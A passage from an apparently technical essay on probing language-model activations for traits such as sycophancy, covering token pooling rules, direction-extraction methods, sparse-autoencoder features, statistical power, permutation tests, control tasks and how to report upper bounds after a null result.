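McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 synthetic texts, and tested them on six other datasets. The attention, softmax and mean rules did best, with small differences between them. The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the test sets, and attention probes on the smaller Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.913 and 0.887. Reading only the last token consistently did poorly. Taking the maximum came close to the best rules only on one set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to determine the label.

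The researchers attribute this ranking to the concept, since whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. With few training texts, the mean was the strongest rule, and the attention and softmax probes needed more texts to overtake it. For a contrast set of 200 texts, learned weights may therefore do worse than a plain average. Learned weights also don't prevent a single word from misleading the probe. The attention probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors until the researchers deleted "emergency".

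Other rules did better in other comparisons. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, with average gains of 0.015 to 0.021 in AUROC on the question-answering datasets. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which tests for environmental, social and governance themes in sentences, the last token worked best for the environmental theme and the maximum worked best for the other two. Both papers take the maximum separately for each feature or dimension before classifying, whereas McKenzie and colleagues take the maximum of the finished scores.

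In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the maximum score over tokens did worse than scoring the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUROC for truthfulness. But the directions came from last-token activations. As the paper notes, the result shows that such directions do not transfer to scoring every token, but it is not evidence about directions fitted on all tokens. A researcher who changes which tokens she reads should therefore fit a new direction on them, as she would at a new layer.

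*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 19 rules, 17 concepts and three models of seven to nine billion parameters. Each concept had 700 training passages per side, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long. The average AUROC was 0.780 for the best rule, which combines windows of tokens, and 0.764 for the last token. The gap is small partly because scores exceeded 0.90 on six easy concepts, such as academic tone. On six concepts of medium difficulty, including toxicity and deference, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Agarwal chose each model's layer by how well the mean performed, which may have slightly disadvantaged the last token, but the ranking of the rules hardly changed at the other layers she tried.

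For some concepts, including causation and contrast, the scores stayed near chance, so the benchmark gives little reason to expect a new pooling rule to turn a clear null result into a clear success. Changing the pooling rule did turn mediocre scores into good ones, and with only 20 held-out texts per group, it is easy to mistake a mediocre score for a null result.

### The highest-scoring tokens

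The dilution example assumed that a trait affects only a few tokens. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern even where annotators had marked many tokens, or many patches of an image, as belonging to a concept. They compared the scores of marked tokens with those of tokens from samples that lack the concept. In one image dataset, the average share of marked tokens that scored above the 98th percentile of the others rose with depth but never exceeded about 40 per cent, so most marked tokens scored within the ordinary range.

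Goldberg and colleagues conclude that most of the marked tokens are largely indistinguishable from the rest. That is a little too strong, because the 98th percentile is a demanding threshold. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, having 40 per cent of the marked tokens above it would correspond to a d′ of 1.8 and an AUROC of 0.90. The real distributions did not fit this assumption, because the marked tokens' scores had a long upper tail. Most images with a concept contained at least one token in that tail, and Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators.

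Detecting a concept from the highest-scoring token alone worked better than the usual rules. On a set of short texts labelled with emotions, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.45 for the highest token, 0.28 for the mean, 0.21 for the last token and 0.19 for a random one. On student essays with marked parts of an argument, the scores were 0.64, 0.51, 0.42 and 0.42, in the same order. For most concepts, detection was best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10 per cent of marked tokens passed. Too many tokens from samples without the concept passed lower thresholds.

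They explain the tail by attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that both look for a concept and write more of it. For two tokens whose scores differ by $\Delta_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, such a head gives

$$\Delta_{\ell+1} = (1 + \lambda\gamma \bar V)\,\Delta_\ell$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ measure how strongly the head looks for the concept and writes it, and $\bar V$ is the variance of the scores, weighted by attention. All gaps grow, and when the scores are skewed upwards, gaps between high scores grow fastest. After many layers, attention would settle on the extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high scores would fade, but real models end before that happens. The theory takes the initial skew for granted. It still gives a reason to expect a few strong tokens in deep layers.

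An annotator can mark the words that express a concept such as joy, but an answer may be sycophantic because it leaves out a correction, and no token marks an omission. Goldberg and colleagues also had labels for individual tokens, whereas a contrast set usually has one label per answer. The maximum is therefore a sensible second test after averaging gives a null result, but not a replacement for averaging. A researcher who trusts a direction from other data can also print the score of every token and check whether the high scores fall on words that make sense.

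Each new rule for combining tokens also raises the best score expected by chance, which was already a problem in the layer sweep. Five rules at 32 layers make 160 tests, which would raise the best AUROC expected by chance from about 0.69 to about 0.75 if the tests were independent. The researcher should therefore choose the layer and the rule together before the final test.

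## Changing the extraction method and the dimensions examined

Without running the model again, a researcher can also reanalyze the saved activations by changing the algorithm used to find a difference between the groups, or the dimensions it is applied to. Either change can turn a null result into a clear separation.

### Four ways to get a direction

The difference of means weights each dimension by how far the group means differ there. It ignores how noisy each dimension is and how the noise in different dimensions is related. The method has no settings to tune, which helps when there are few texts. It fails when the trait shifts activations one way in some texts and the opposite way in others, because the shifts cancel.

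Another method applies principal component analysis to the differences between the two activations in each pair. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version in which the researcher first centres the differences by subtracting their average, then keeps the direction of largest variance. If she always subtracts the activation for the text without the trait from the activation for the text with it, the average difference is the shift due to the trait, and centring removes it. The first component then follows whatever else varies from pair to pair. She can avoid this by reversing the order of subtraction in a random half of the pairs before centring. Even then, the first component captures the trait only if the trait's shift is large compared with the other differences between paired texts.

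The direction this method returns also has an arbitrary sign, so she needs labelled examples to decide which end stands for sycophancy. If she skips this step, an AUROC of 0.9 for one trait and an AUROC of 0.1 for another average to 0.5, although both directions separate their groups well.

Principal components can reveal an axis that the difference of means misses. In Othello, the average difference between black and white discs is close to zero, but the differences within individual pairs vary widely along the "mine"/"yours" axis. The scores of black and white discs still overlap on that axis, so the researcher would have to notice that the pairs form two clusters and work out why.

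Unlike the difference of means, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression take the noise into account. As Braun notes, discriminant analysis gives the same direction as the difference of means if both groups have the same covariance and the noise is equal in all directions. For normally distributed groups with a shared covariance, the best logistic regression weights point in the same direction as the discriminant. With few texts, however, the researcher has to penalise large weights. A very strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the gradient is proportional to $\mu$, so logistic regression gives the same direction as the difference of means.

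### Noise that two dimensions share

A two-dimensional example shows how much the noise can matter. Suppose the first dimension responds to flattery and the warmth of the conversation, and the second responds almost only to warmth. Within each group, both dimensions have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Flattery raises the first dimension by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

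The difference of means points along the first dimension, which gives a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. On its own, the second dimension has an AUROC of 0.5. But it is a good guide to how much of the first dimension's value is due to warmth, and discriminant analysis uses it to subtract most of that noise. Its weights are

$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu \propto (1,\,-0.9)$$

The trait still shifts the score $h_1 - 0.9\,h_2$ by 1, but the variance of the score is only

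$$1 + 0.9^2 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$$

so d′ is $1/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.29$ and AUROC is 0.95. The table adds the two versions of principal component analysis, assuming that the noise in the two texts of a pair is independent.

| Method | Direction | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Principal component of paired differences, half of them reversed | (0.80, 0.61) | 0.58 | 0.66 |
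| Principal component of paired differences, all in the same order | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Discriminant analysis, or logistic regression with ample data | (1, −0.9) | 2.29 | 0.95 |

With 20 held-out texts per group, a researcher could easily take the scores of 0.64 and 0.66 for null results.

In a real model, she would have to estimate millions of such correlations from her 160 fitting texts, so the theoretically better method may perform worse in practice.

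### Comparisons on many concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept. Agarwal's newer comparison used about ten times as many texts and averaged over all the concepts and token rules in her benchmark.

| Method | AUROC, Wu and colleagues | AUROC, Agarwal |
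|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.737 |
| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.731 |
| Principal component of differences | – | 0.706 |
| Principal component of differences scaled to equal length | 0.712 | 0.591 |
| Principal component of the texts with the concept | 0.652 | – |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | – |

The extraction method can determine whether a researcher gets a null result. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.955, while the principal component of the texts with the concept had 0.559. The principal component is computed without the texts that lack the concept, and centring removes whatever the texts with the concept have in common, so this method can find the concept only if its strength varies a lot among them.

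Logistic regression did no better than the difference of means in either study, so noise that a probe could cancel may be rare, or too hard to estimate from this many texts. The concepts in AxBench were also easy to detect, since word counts alone scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues took them from a list that they describe as skewed towards concepts tied to particular tokens. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the ordinary texts without it, so differences in style may have helped every method. Sycophancy is less closely tied to particular words, so the ranking of methods may not hold for it.

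In Agarwal's averages, causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality have suspiciously low AUROCs, between 0.39 and 0.41. She describes these scores as near chance and attributes them to the models' representations. With about 1,400 texts per concept, sampling error can't explain scores so far below 0.5. For all four concepts, the text without the concept is a rewritten version of the passage with it. Cross-validation may have split these pairs between training and test sets, which can push a probe that memorises passages below chance. A more flexible probe, which memorises more easily, scored even lower. The models may therefore represent these concepts, and repeating the test with each pair kept together would help settle whether they do.

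For some traits, one direction may not be enough. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six concepts with many values, such as animals and countries. Subspaces of several dimensions, each centred on the concept's average activation, did better than single directions, mostly because of the centring and less because of the dimensions chosen. *MAxBench* scored the methods by steering, so the result does not directly concern separability. But if sycophancy comes in several kinds, training a probe to tell them apart may work better than giving them all one label.

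### Random directions

Accuracy above 50 per cent is not enough to show that an extraction method works. The 2023 forum post *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* tested directions for pleasantness in Llama-2-7b-chat by measuring how often each one picked out the sentence describing the more pleasant situation in a pair. Random directions were right about 60 per cent of the time in later layers. Logistic regression reached about 83 per cent. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" reached about 78 per cent without any training data.

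How can a random direction work at all? After drawing each direction, the researchers turned it to point towards greater pleasantness, so it only had to be informative, whichever way it originally pointed. Suppose the trait shifts a typical dimension by $\delta$ standard deviations of the pair differences. If the noise is spread fairly evenly over many dimensions, the expected accuracy of a random direction is

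$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan \delta}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.32. Pleasantness, or something correlated with it in these sentences, therefore had a modest effect on many dimensions. A researcher whose method scored 60 per cent on such data would learn that the groups differ, but her direction would be no better than a random one.

To set the baseline, she can draw several hundred random directions, choose each one's sign using the fitting texts, and score them on the held-out texts. Her method should beat nearly all of them, not just their average. She should not choose the signs using the held-out texts, because with only 20 pairs this alone would give useless directions an average accuracy of about 59 per cent.

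The random baseline can also reveal a mistake. If random directions reliably beat 50 per cent but the trained direction does not, the activations contain the information and the extraction is probably at fault.

### A trait spread thinly over the dimensions

A researcher may test only part of the activation, such as single dimensions, a few selected ones, or the leading principal components. This leaves fewer weights to estimate, but a null result applies only to that part. In the example with correlated noise, the first principal component of the pooled activations accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, but testing it alone gives an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.95.

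Testing every dimension separately can still miss a trait that is spread across many of them. Suppose the trait shifts each of the 4,096 dimensions by 0.05 standard deviations, and their noise is independent. Each dimension alone has an AUROC of 0.51, whereas their sum has a d′ of 3.2 and an AUROC of 0.99. With 80 fitting texts per group, a dimension would have to shift by about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant after correction for 4,096 tests, so the researcher would almost certainly get a null result in every dimension. Yet the difference of means, estimated from the same texts, would give an AUROC of about 0.75 on new texts.

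Single-dimension tests do better when the trait is concentrated in a few dimensions. In the earlier example, where one axis out of 4,096 separated the groups almost perfectly, the difference of means reached an AUROC of only 0.53 on new texts. If that axis were one of the model's own dimensions, testing the dimensions one at a time would find it. There is little reason to expect a trait to line up with a single dimension of the residual stream, but single units are more natural candidates inside an MLP, where the model applies a nonlinear function to each unit, or neuron, separately.

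*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects single dimensions by how consistently they separate the two texts in a pair. A dimension's score is the share of pairs in which its value is higher in the positive text, or the share in which it is lower, whichever is larger. This score also needs a baseline, because with 80 pairs and 4,096 independent dimensions unrelated to the trait, the best dimension would still score about 0.7 by chance.

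In their steering experiments on one attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat, steering some dimensions improved the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, while steering others made them worse. Steering one dimension raised accuracy from 70.5 to 74.5 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for the better of two methods that steered the whole head. But that dimension was the best of 32 they tried, so some of its advantage may be luck.

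### Persona style in three attention heads

Attention heads are a natural unit to test because each produces its own output before the layer adds the outputs together. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) traced six personas, including a sycophantic one, to a few heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It compared the directions of persona vectors extracted at every layer. The direction in the residual stream changed sharply after the attention output of one layer, usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and was stable from there on.

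They then measured how much each head in that layer contributed. Let $u_i$ be the difference between the two groups' mean outputs from head $i$, as added to the residual stream, and $u$ the sum over all heads. The head's contribution is

$$s_i = u_i \cdot u, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \sum_i s_i = \lVert u \rVert^2$$

In each model, the same three heads had the highest contributions for all six personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama. When the researchers prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of high-contribution heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero, the persona weakened sharply. Removing random heads had no such effect. The model stayed coherent and kept its general knowledge. Together, these results are good evidence that the high-contribution heads help produce the persona's style.

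A researcher who tested another head in the same layer might get a null result even though the layer as a whole plays a large part in sycophancy. But a low contribution doesn't by itself show that a head fails to separate the groups, because the formula doesn't account for noise. A head with a small mean difference could still separate them well if it had very little noise. The researcher also shouldn't expect to find three such heads in every model. Izawa and colleagues found them in several layers of two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B.

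### Features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. It first computes the strengths $z$ of the features and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and researchers usually have a language model describe the texts that activate it. Testing only a feature described as "sycophancy" may not be enough.

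Wu and colleagues found that choosing autoencoder features by their descriptions gave an average AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.917 when they chose the feature that best separated the labelled training texts. A null result for the "sycophancy" feature may therefore mean only that its description is wrong. The autoencoder may also have split the trait among several features or have no feature for it.

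Probes improve when they combine more features, but on average they give no advantage over probes on the original activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets. For each dataset, they selected the features whose average strength differed most between the groups and trained a logistic regression on them. Probes that used more features did better on average. The researchers then used validation data to choose between these probes and five standard methods applied directly to Gemma-2-9B's activations. With ample data, they chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including feature probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance. Feature probes also gave no average advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or noisy labels, and they often generalised worse to texts of a different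 kind.

So if a well-trained probe on the full activation has failed to detect the trait, features from a sparse autoencoder are unlikely to succeed, though they occasionally helped on individual datasets. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering, but this does not change the detection results.

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoder features to clean up activations. The method keeps the 1,000 to 10,000 features that differ most between the groups, sets the rest to zero, rebuilds the activations and extracts a new direction from them. With the difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B, the best of four settings raised the success rate of steering for sycophancy from 16 to 26 per cent. On 50 test prompts, that is a net change in 13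 answers instead of 8, which could easily be chance. For refusal, the best setting did slightly worse than the original method.

Choosing features by their average difference also systematically discards dimensions that have the same mean in both groups, even though a probe may need them to cancel noise in other dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, this rule discards the second dimension, and AUROC drops from 0.95 to 0.76. Feng and colleagues' score has the same weakness because it is also computed separately for each dimension.

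### What remains outside the chosen dimensions

Finding a trait in some dimensions does not show that it is missing from the others. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for gender in BERT's activations for short biographies. A single direction found by logistic regression predicted gender as well as the full activation did. But after they removed that direction, a new probe could still recover much of the gender information from what remained. Removing the direction found by LEACE instead left almost none of it.

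The forum post on pleasantness reports the same pattern. Removing the direction found by logistic regression did not noticeably affect a new classifier's performance, but removing the difference of means made it much worse. In the correlated-noise example, if the researcher projects out the discriminant direction, another direction still gives an AUROC of 0.63. If she projects out the difference of means instead, only the second dimension is left, with an AUROC of 0.5. Removing the direction that reads a trait best therefore does not necessarily hide the trait from other linear probes.

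A subspace can also seem to lack information about a trait because the researcher chose it using the wrong data. Naowarat and colleagues used recordings of 40 people to estimate a 40-dimensional subspace for speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model, but it was poor at distinguishing 40 new speakers. When they estimated the subspace from the new speakers' recordings instead, the results were nearly as good as with the full activation. Estimating it from 1,172 speakers helped only a little, and they needed many more dimensions to capture most of the information. Similarly, a subspace chosen using one set of sycophantic answers could miss the dimensions that matter for another kind of flattery.

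## Controls that make a failure to find the trait informative

A researcher can look for the trait again by changing the layer, token, text or method. If she has too few texts, she can miss it every time, and if she tries enough combinations, one will seem to succeed by luck. She needs to know how likely each mistake is in her experiment before she can learn much from a null result.

### Too few texts to find the direction

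Suppose the two groups' means are 2 apart, and the noise is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Along the trait's own direction, d′ is then 2 and AUROC is 0.92. The researcher doesn't know this direction, so she estimates it by taking the difference between the means of $n$ texts in each group:

$$\hat\mu = \mu + \varepsilon$$

As in the earlier example with one informative axis, the sampling error $\varepsilon$ has a variance of $2/n$ in every dimension, which gives it a squared length of about $2d/n$ over $d$ dimensions. In a space this large, a random error is almost perpendicular to $\mu$, so the squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras' theorem, and $\hat\mu$ has a length of about $\sqrt{d'^2 + 2d/n}$. Its component along $\mu$ is still about d′. The cosine between the estimated and the true direction is the ratio of the two,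 which for 100 texts per group gives

$$\cos(\hat\mu, \mu) \approx \frac{d'}{\sqrt{d'^2 + 2d/n}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{4 + 2 \cdot 4096/100}} \approx 0.22$$

On new texts, the group means are 2 × 0.22, or about 0.43, apart along the estimated direction. The standard deviation is still 1, because the noise is the same in every direction. So d′ drops from 2 to 0.43, and AUROC drops from 0.92 to $\Phi(0.43/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.62.

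| Fitting texts per group | Cosine with the true direction | AUROC on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.92 |

For a cosine of 0.5, a researcher needs about 683 texts per group if the trait's d′ is 2, and four times as many if it is 1.

A trait's direction is usually easier to estimate from real activations than in this example, because most of their noise lies in comparatively few directions. With unequal noise, the cosine between the estimated and true directions becomes $\sqrt{n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}/(1 + n \cdot \mathrm{SNR})}$, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio defined earlier, about 0.0005 in the example. The stories of Scherbakov and colleagues had a ratio of around 0.1, so a direction estimated from 8 stories per side has a cosine of 0.62 to 0.69 with the true one. But they averaged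 over long stories written to show a contrast, and a subtle trait in short answers may be much harder to estimate.

The held-out texts can also be too few. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, treat the search for social bias in a model as a problem of statistical power. By their formula, a researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level and wants to detect a direction with a true AUROC of $A$ in 80 per cent of experiments needs about

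$$N \approx \frac{(1.64 + 0.84)^2}{3\,(A - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

held-out texts, half of them in each group. That is 143 texts for an AUROC of 0.62 and 824 for an AUROC of 0.55. With only 20 per group, she would detect the AUROC of 0.62 a little over a third of the time.

Hai and Li show that a probe's score can fall substantially without any change in the model. When every sentence mentioned a demographic group, linear probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of six models and four kinds of bias. When only 30 per cent of 300 sentences mentioned one, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73. According to their theory, no classifier could have exceeded 0.755 on this mixture, because the other sentences carried no information about the label. They also describe an audit of 100 sentences with even fewer mentions, in which the same probe scores 0.55. This score is indistinguishable from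 chance, and they would report the result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

When data was scarce, more flexible probes missed the difference more often. Across 72 settings with 300 sentences each, linear probes detected it in 69, a small neural network in 53, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary in 46.

### A search over 384 combinations

A researcher who tries 32 layers, three choices of token and four extraction methods runs 384 tests. With 50 held-out texts per group, the AUROC of a useless direction has a standard deviation of 0.058. If the tests were independent and all 384 directions were useless, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.67 on average, and about 19 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. The real trait in the previous example scored only 0.62, so she would probably report the wrong combination of layer, token and method.

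The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Each test would then need an AUROC of about 0.71 to pass. This is stricter than necessary, because tests at neighbouring layers tend to produce false positives together.

A permutation test takes this overlap into account. For each pair of texts, the researcher tosses a coin and swaps the two labels if it comes up heads. She then repeats the whole search with the new labels, including the fitting, and records only the highest AUROC of the 384. If she does this 999 times and $k$ of the shuffled searches match or beat her real result, the p-value is

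$$p = \frac{k + 1}{1000}$$

Each shuffled maximum is already taken over all 384 combinations, so the p-value needs no further correction. She must use the same swapped labels for every combination within a shuffle, because otherwise the shuffled tests would lose the overlap that the real ones have. She doesn't have to run the model again, but she does have to fit 383,616 directions, which is quick for the difference of means and slow for logistic regression.

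Resampling only the texts that a fitted probe is scored on ignores the chance variation in fitting the probe. *Excess Separability* (Florian Braun, 2026; not the Braun of the steering thesis) compared this method with a permutation test that refitted the probe, in a test of whether a model had seen a benchmark during training. In simulations with no real difference, resampling with a fixed probe gave false positives up to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the permutation test.

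The same applies to anything else she estimates from the data. Florian Braun subtracted an estimated baseline from the scores and got one nominally significant result, with a p-value of 0.0075. Accounting for the uncertainty in the baseline raised the p-value to 0.0745.

The researcher should shuffle only labels that would be interchangeable if the trait made no difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate successful from failed states in a model's reasoning. A probe could do this by detecting how far along the reasoning is, since the success rate varies with position. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. On average, the real probes' AUROC was 0.284 higher than the shuffled probes' in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher in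 Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes must have used more than position.

Repeating the analysis on new splits of the same texts does not provide independent evidence. Hai and Li found that treating five such repeats as independent raised the false positive rate from 5 per cent to between 22 and 37 per cent. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) runs a similar risk when it uses a t-test to compare repeated runs of real probes with runs of probes fitted on shuffled labels. It guards against this by also requiring the real probes to be at least 5 per cent more accurate. But a probe that is reliably 3 per cent more accurate still fails this test, so a failure in that study doesn't mean the probe detected nothing.

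A permutation test corrects only for choices that the researcher repeats in every shuffle. If she dropped some questions after seeing an early result, the shuffled searches don't include that choice. A single final test on texts she hasn't used, as in the layer sweep, guards against this.

A wide search also weakens a null result. A single planned test with 50 held-out texts per group would detect a direction with a true AUROC of 0.62 about two thirds of the time. With the Bonferroni threshold for 384 tests, that chance drops to about 6 per cent. A permutation threshold would be somewhat lower, but a trait this hard to read would still usually fail to reach it. If she has good reason to expect the trait in certain layers, she should test those first and treat the rest as exploration.

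### Random labels that a probe can learn

A control task uses random labels that a probe can still learn, whereas labels shuffled text by text are impossible to predict on new texts. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea in a study that probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb.

In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had one random tag out of 45, so "dog" had the same tag wherever it appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

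| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising words. Comparing layers by accuracy alone can also mislead. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer because they can identify the word more easily from it.

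Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe determines the control score. Control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the score also depends on how easily the word can be identified from the activations.

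Control tasks mainly test whether a probe's success can be trusted, and they are limited even at that. If sycophantic answers contain more exclamation marks than the others, a probe that reads only exclamation marks can be highly selective. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence than Barez and colleagues suggest when they write that it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

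The dependence on the activations that *Probing via Prompting* found is useful for interpreting a null result. In the persona vectors pipeline, the researcher can give each of the 20 questions a random label, fit a probe on the answers from eight of the ten system prompts, and test it on the answers from the other two. If the probe succeeds, the procedure can at least detect which question the model was answering. If it fails, the researcher has no reason to trust the same procedure's failure to find sycophancy.

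### Positive controls and planted signals

However, identifying the question is easy. A positive control is a property known to be present, which the procedure must detect before its null results count. Ideally, it is about as hard to detect as the trait. In the bias experiments, every sentence that mentioned a group contained an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman", and the estimated d′ was between 8 and 40, so the groups hardly overlapped. Passing such a control rules out a broken program but doesn't show that the probe could detect a trait with a d′ of 1.

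A better control for sycophancy would be another property that depends on the whole answer, such as whether it supports the user's proposal. A judge should first confirm that both the trait and the control property are present in the texts. The researcher should use the same texts, tokens and number of fitting examples for both.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used several controls together to interpret a null result, although it studied models' self-reports rather than a trait. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones with an AUROC of about 0.5007.

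Two controls show that the procedure was not at fault. A model fine-tuned to report such alterations classified all 100 real and all 100 sham trials correctly under the same procedure. In two of the original models, a linear probe on the activations also detected whether an alteration had taken place, with accuracies of 95.8 and 75.0 per cent. None of 200 probes refitted on shuffled labels did as well. The activations of these two models therefore contained the information, even though their answers didn't express it.

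A positive control can fail for more than one reason. Florian Braun also tested models that researchers had deliberately trained on the benchmark, and again found no sign that they represented its questions differently. The procedure may not have been sensitive enough, or these models may not represent familiarity with a question in a form that a linear probe can read. It was certain that the models had seen the questions but not that they represented this fact, so the paper leaves open why the control failed.

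Planting a signal avoids this ambiguity. The researcher takes only texts without the trait, splits them at random into two groups and adds a small vector to the saved activations of one group. She then runs her whole search and checks whether it detects the difference. She repeats this with new splits and vectors of different lengths to learn how strong the signal must be for the search to detect it, say, 80 per cent of the time.

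The result depends on the planted vector's direction, because a signal is easier to detect along a direction in which activations vary little. The researcher can plant both random vectors and scaled-down directions of traits she has already found. Planting signals in saved activations tests only the extraction method, so she still needs an ordinary positive control to check whether she read the wrong tokens.

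Fully synthetic data are a weaker substitute, because their noise may differ from that of real data. In simulations, Florian Braun's procedure had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one to two percentage points in accuracy. On text from real benchmarks and corpora, the baseline varied by up to 29.1 points between layers, and correcting for it added more noise than the simulations suggested. Synthetic data are still useful for testing a theory. Hai and Li planted differences of known size and found that the number of sentences that had to mention a group was about 2 to 2.5 times what their formula predicted. The formula assumes that the best direction is known, but a probe has to estimate it.

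### Reporting an upper bound

After a null result, the researcher can report the largest difference her data still allow, which is more informative than calling the trait "absent". Suppose she observes an AUROC of 0.52 with 50 held-out texts per group. Adding 1.64 standard errors gives a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.62.

This bound applies to the direction she tested, which may be far from the best one. If she estimated that direction from 100 texts per group and the noise is equal in all 4,096 dimensions, she can use the cosine formula in reverse to find how strong a trait would produce an AUROC of 0.62 on new texts. That trait would have a d′ of almost 2 and an AUROC of 0.92 along the best direction, so her null result cannot exclude even a trait as strong as the one in the first example.

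| Fitting texts per group | Held-out texts per group | Upper bound for the tested direction | Upper bound for the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

All three rows assume an observed AUROC of 0.52. Real noise is unequal, so the last column is only a guide. The weakest planted signal she can reliably detect is a better basis for the bound.

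A researcher should not estimate the bound from the texts used for fitting. In a simulation by Hai and Li with 768 dimensions, 300 texts and no difference between the groups, the usual estimate of d′ over the full space was 3.24. Cross-fitting, which estimates the difference between the means separately in two halves of the data, reduced it to 0.50.

An equivalence test assumes that the groups differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses the AUROC below which a difference would be too small to matter, for example 0.55. She claims equivalence only if the upper confidence bound on the AUROC is below that value. If the true AUROC is 0.5, she needs about 410 held-out texts per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence. With 50 per group, the observed AUROC would have to be below about 0.45, which is unlikely when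 the true value is 0.5.

Ferrara used an equivalence test on 11,216 paired trials to bound the advantage over chance at less than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. For scores without ties, sampling error alone would be about 0.4 points. The bound is probably this tight because the models nearly always gave the same answer whether or not they had been altered, so most comparisons were ties.

This upper bound applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers. Even a very tight bound on those answers doesn't limit what a different way of reading the same model could detect. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same answer, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. But it reported lower confidence after a real alteration, and this confidence had an AUROC of 0.647.

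### An experiment on the path not taken

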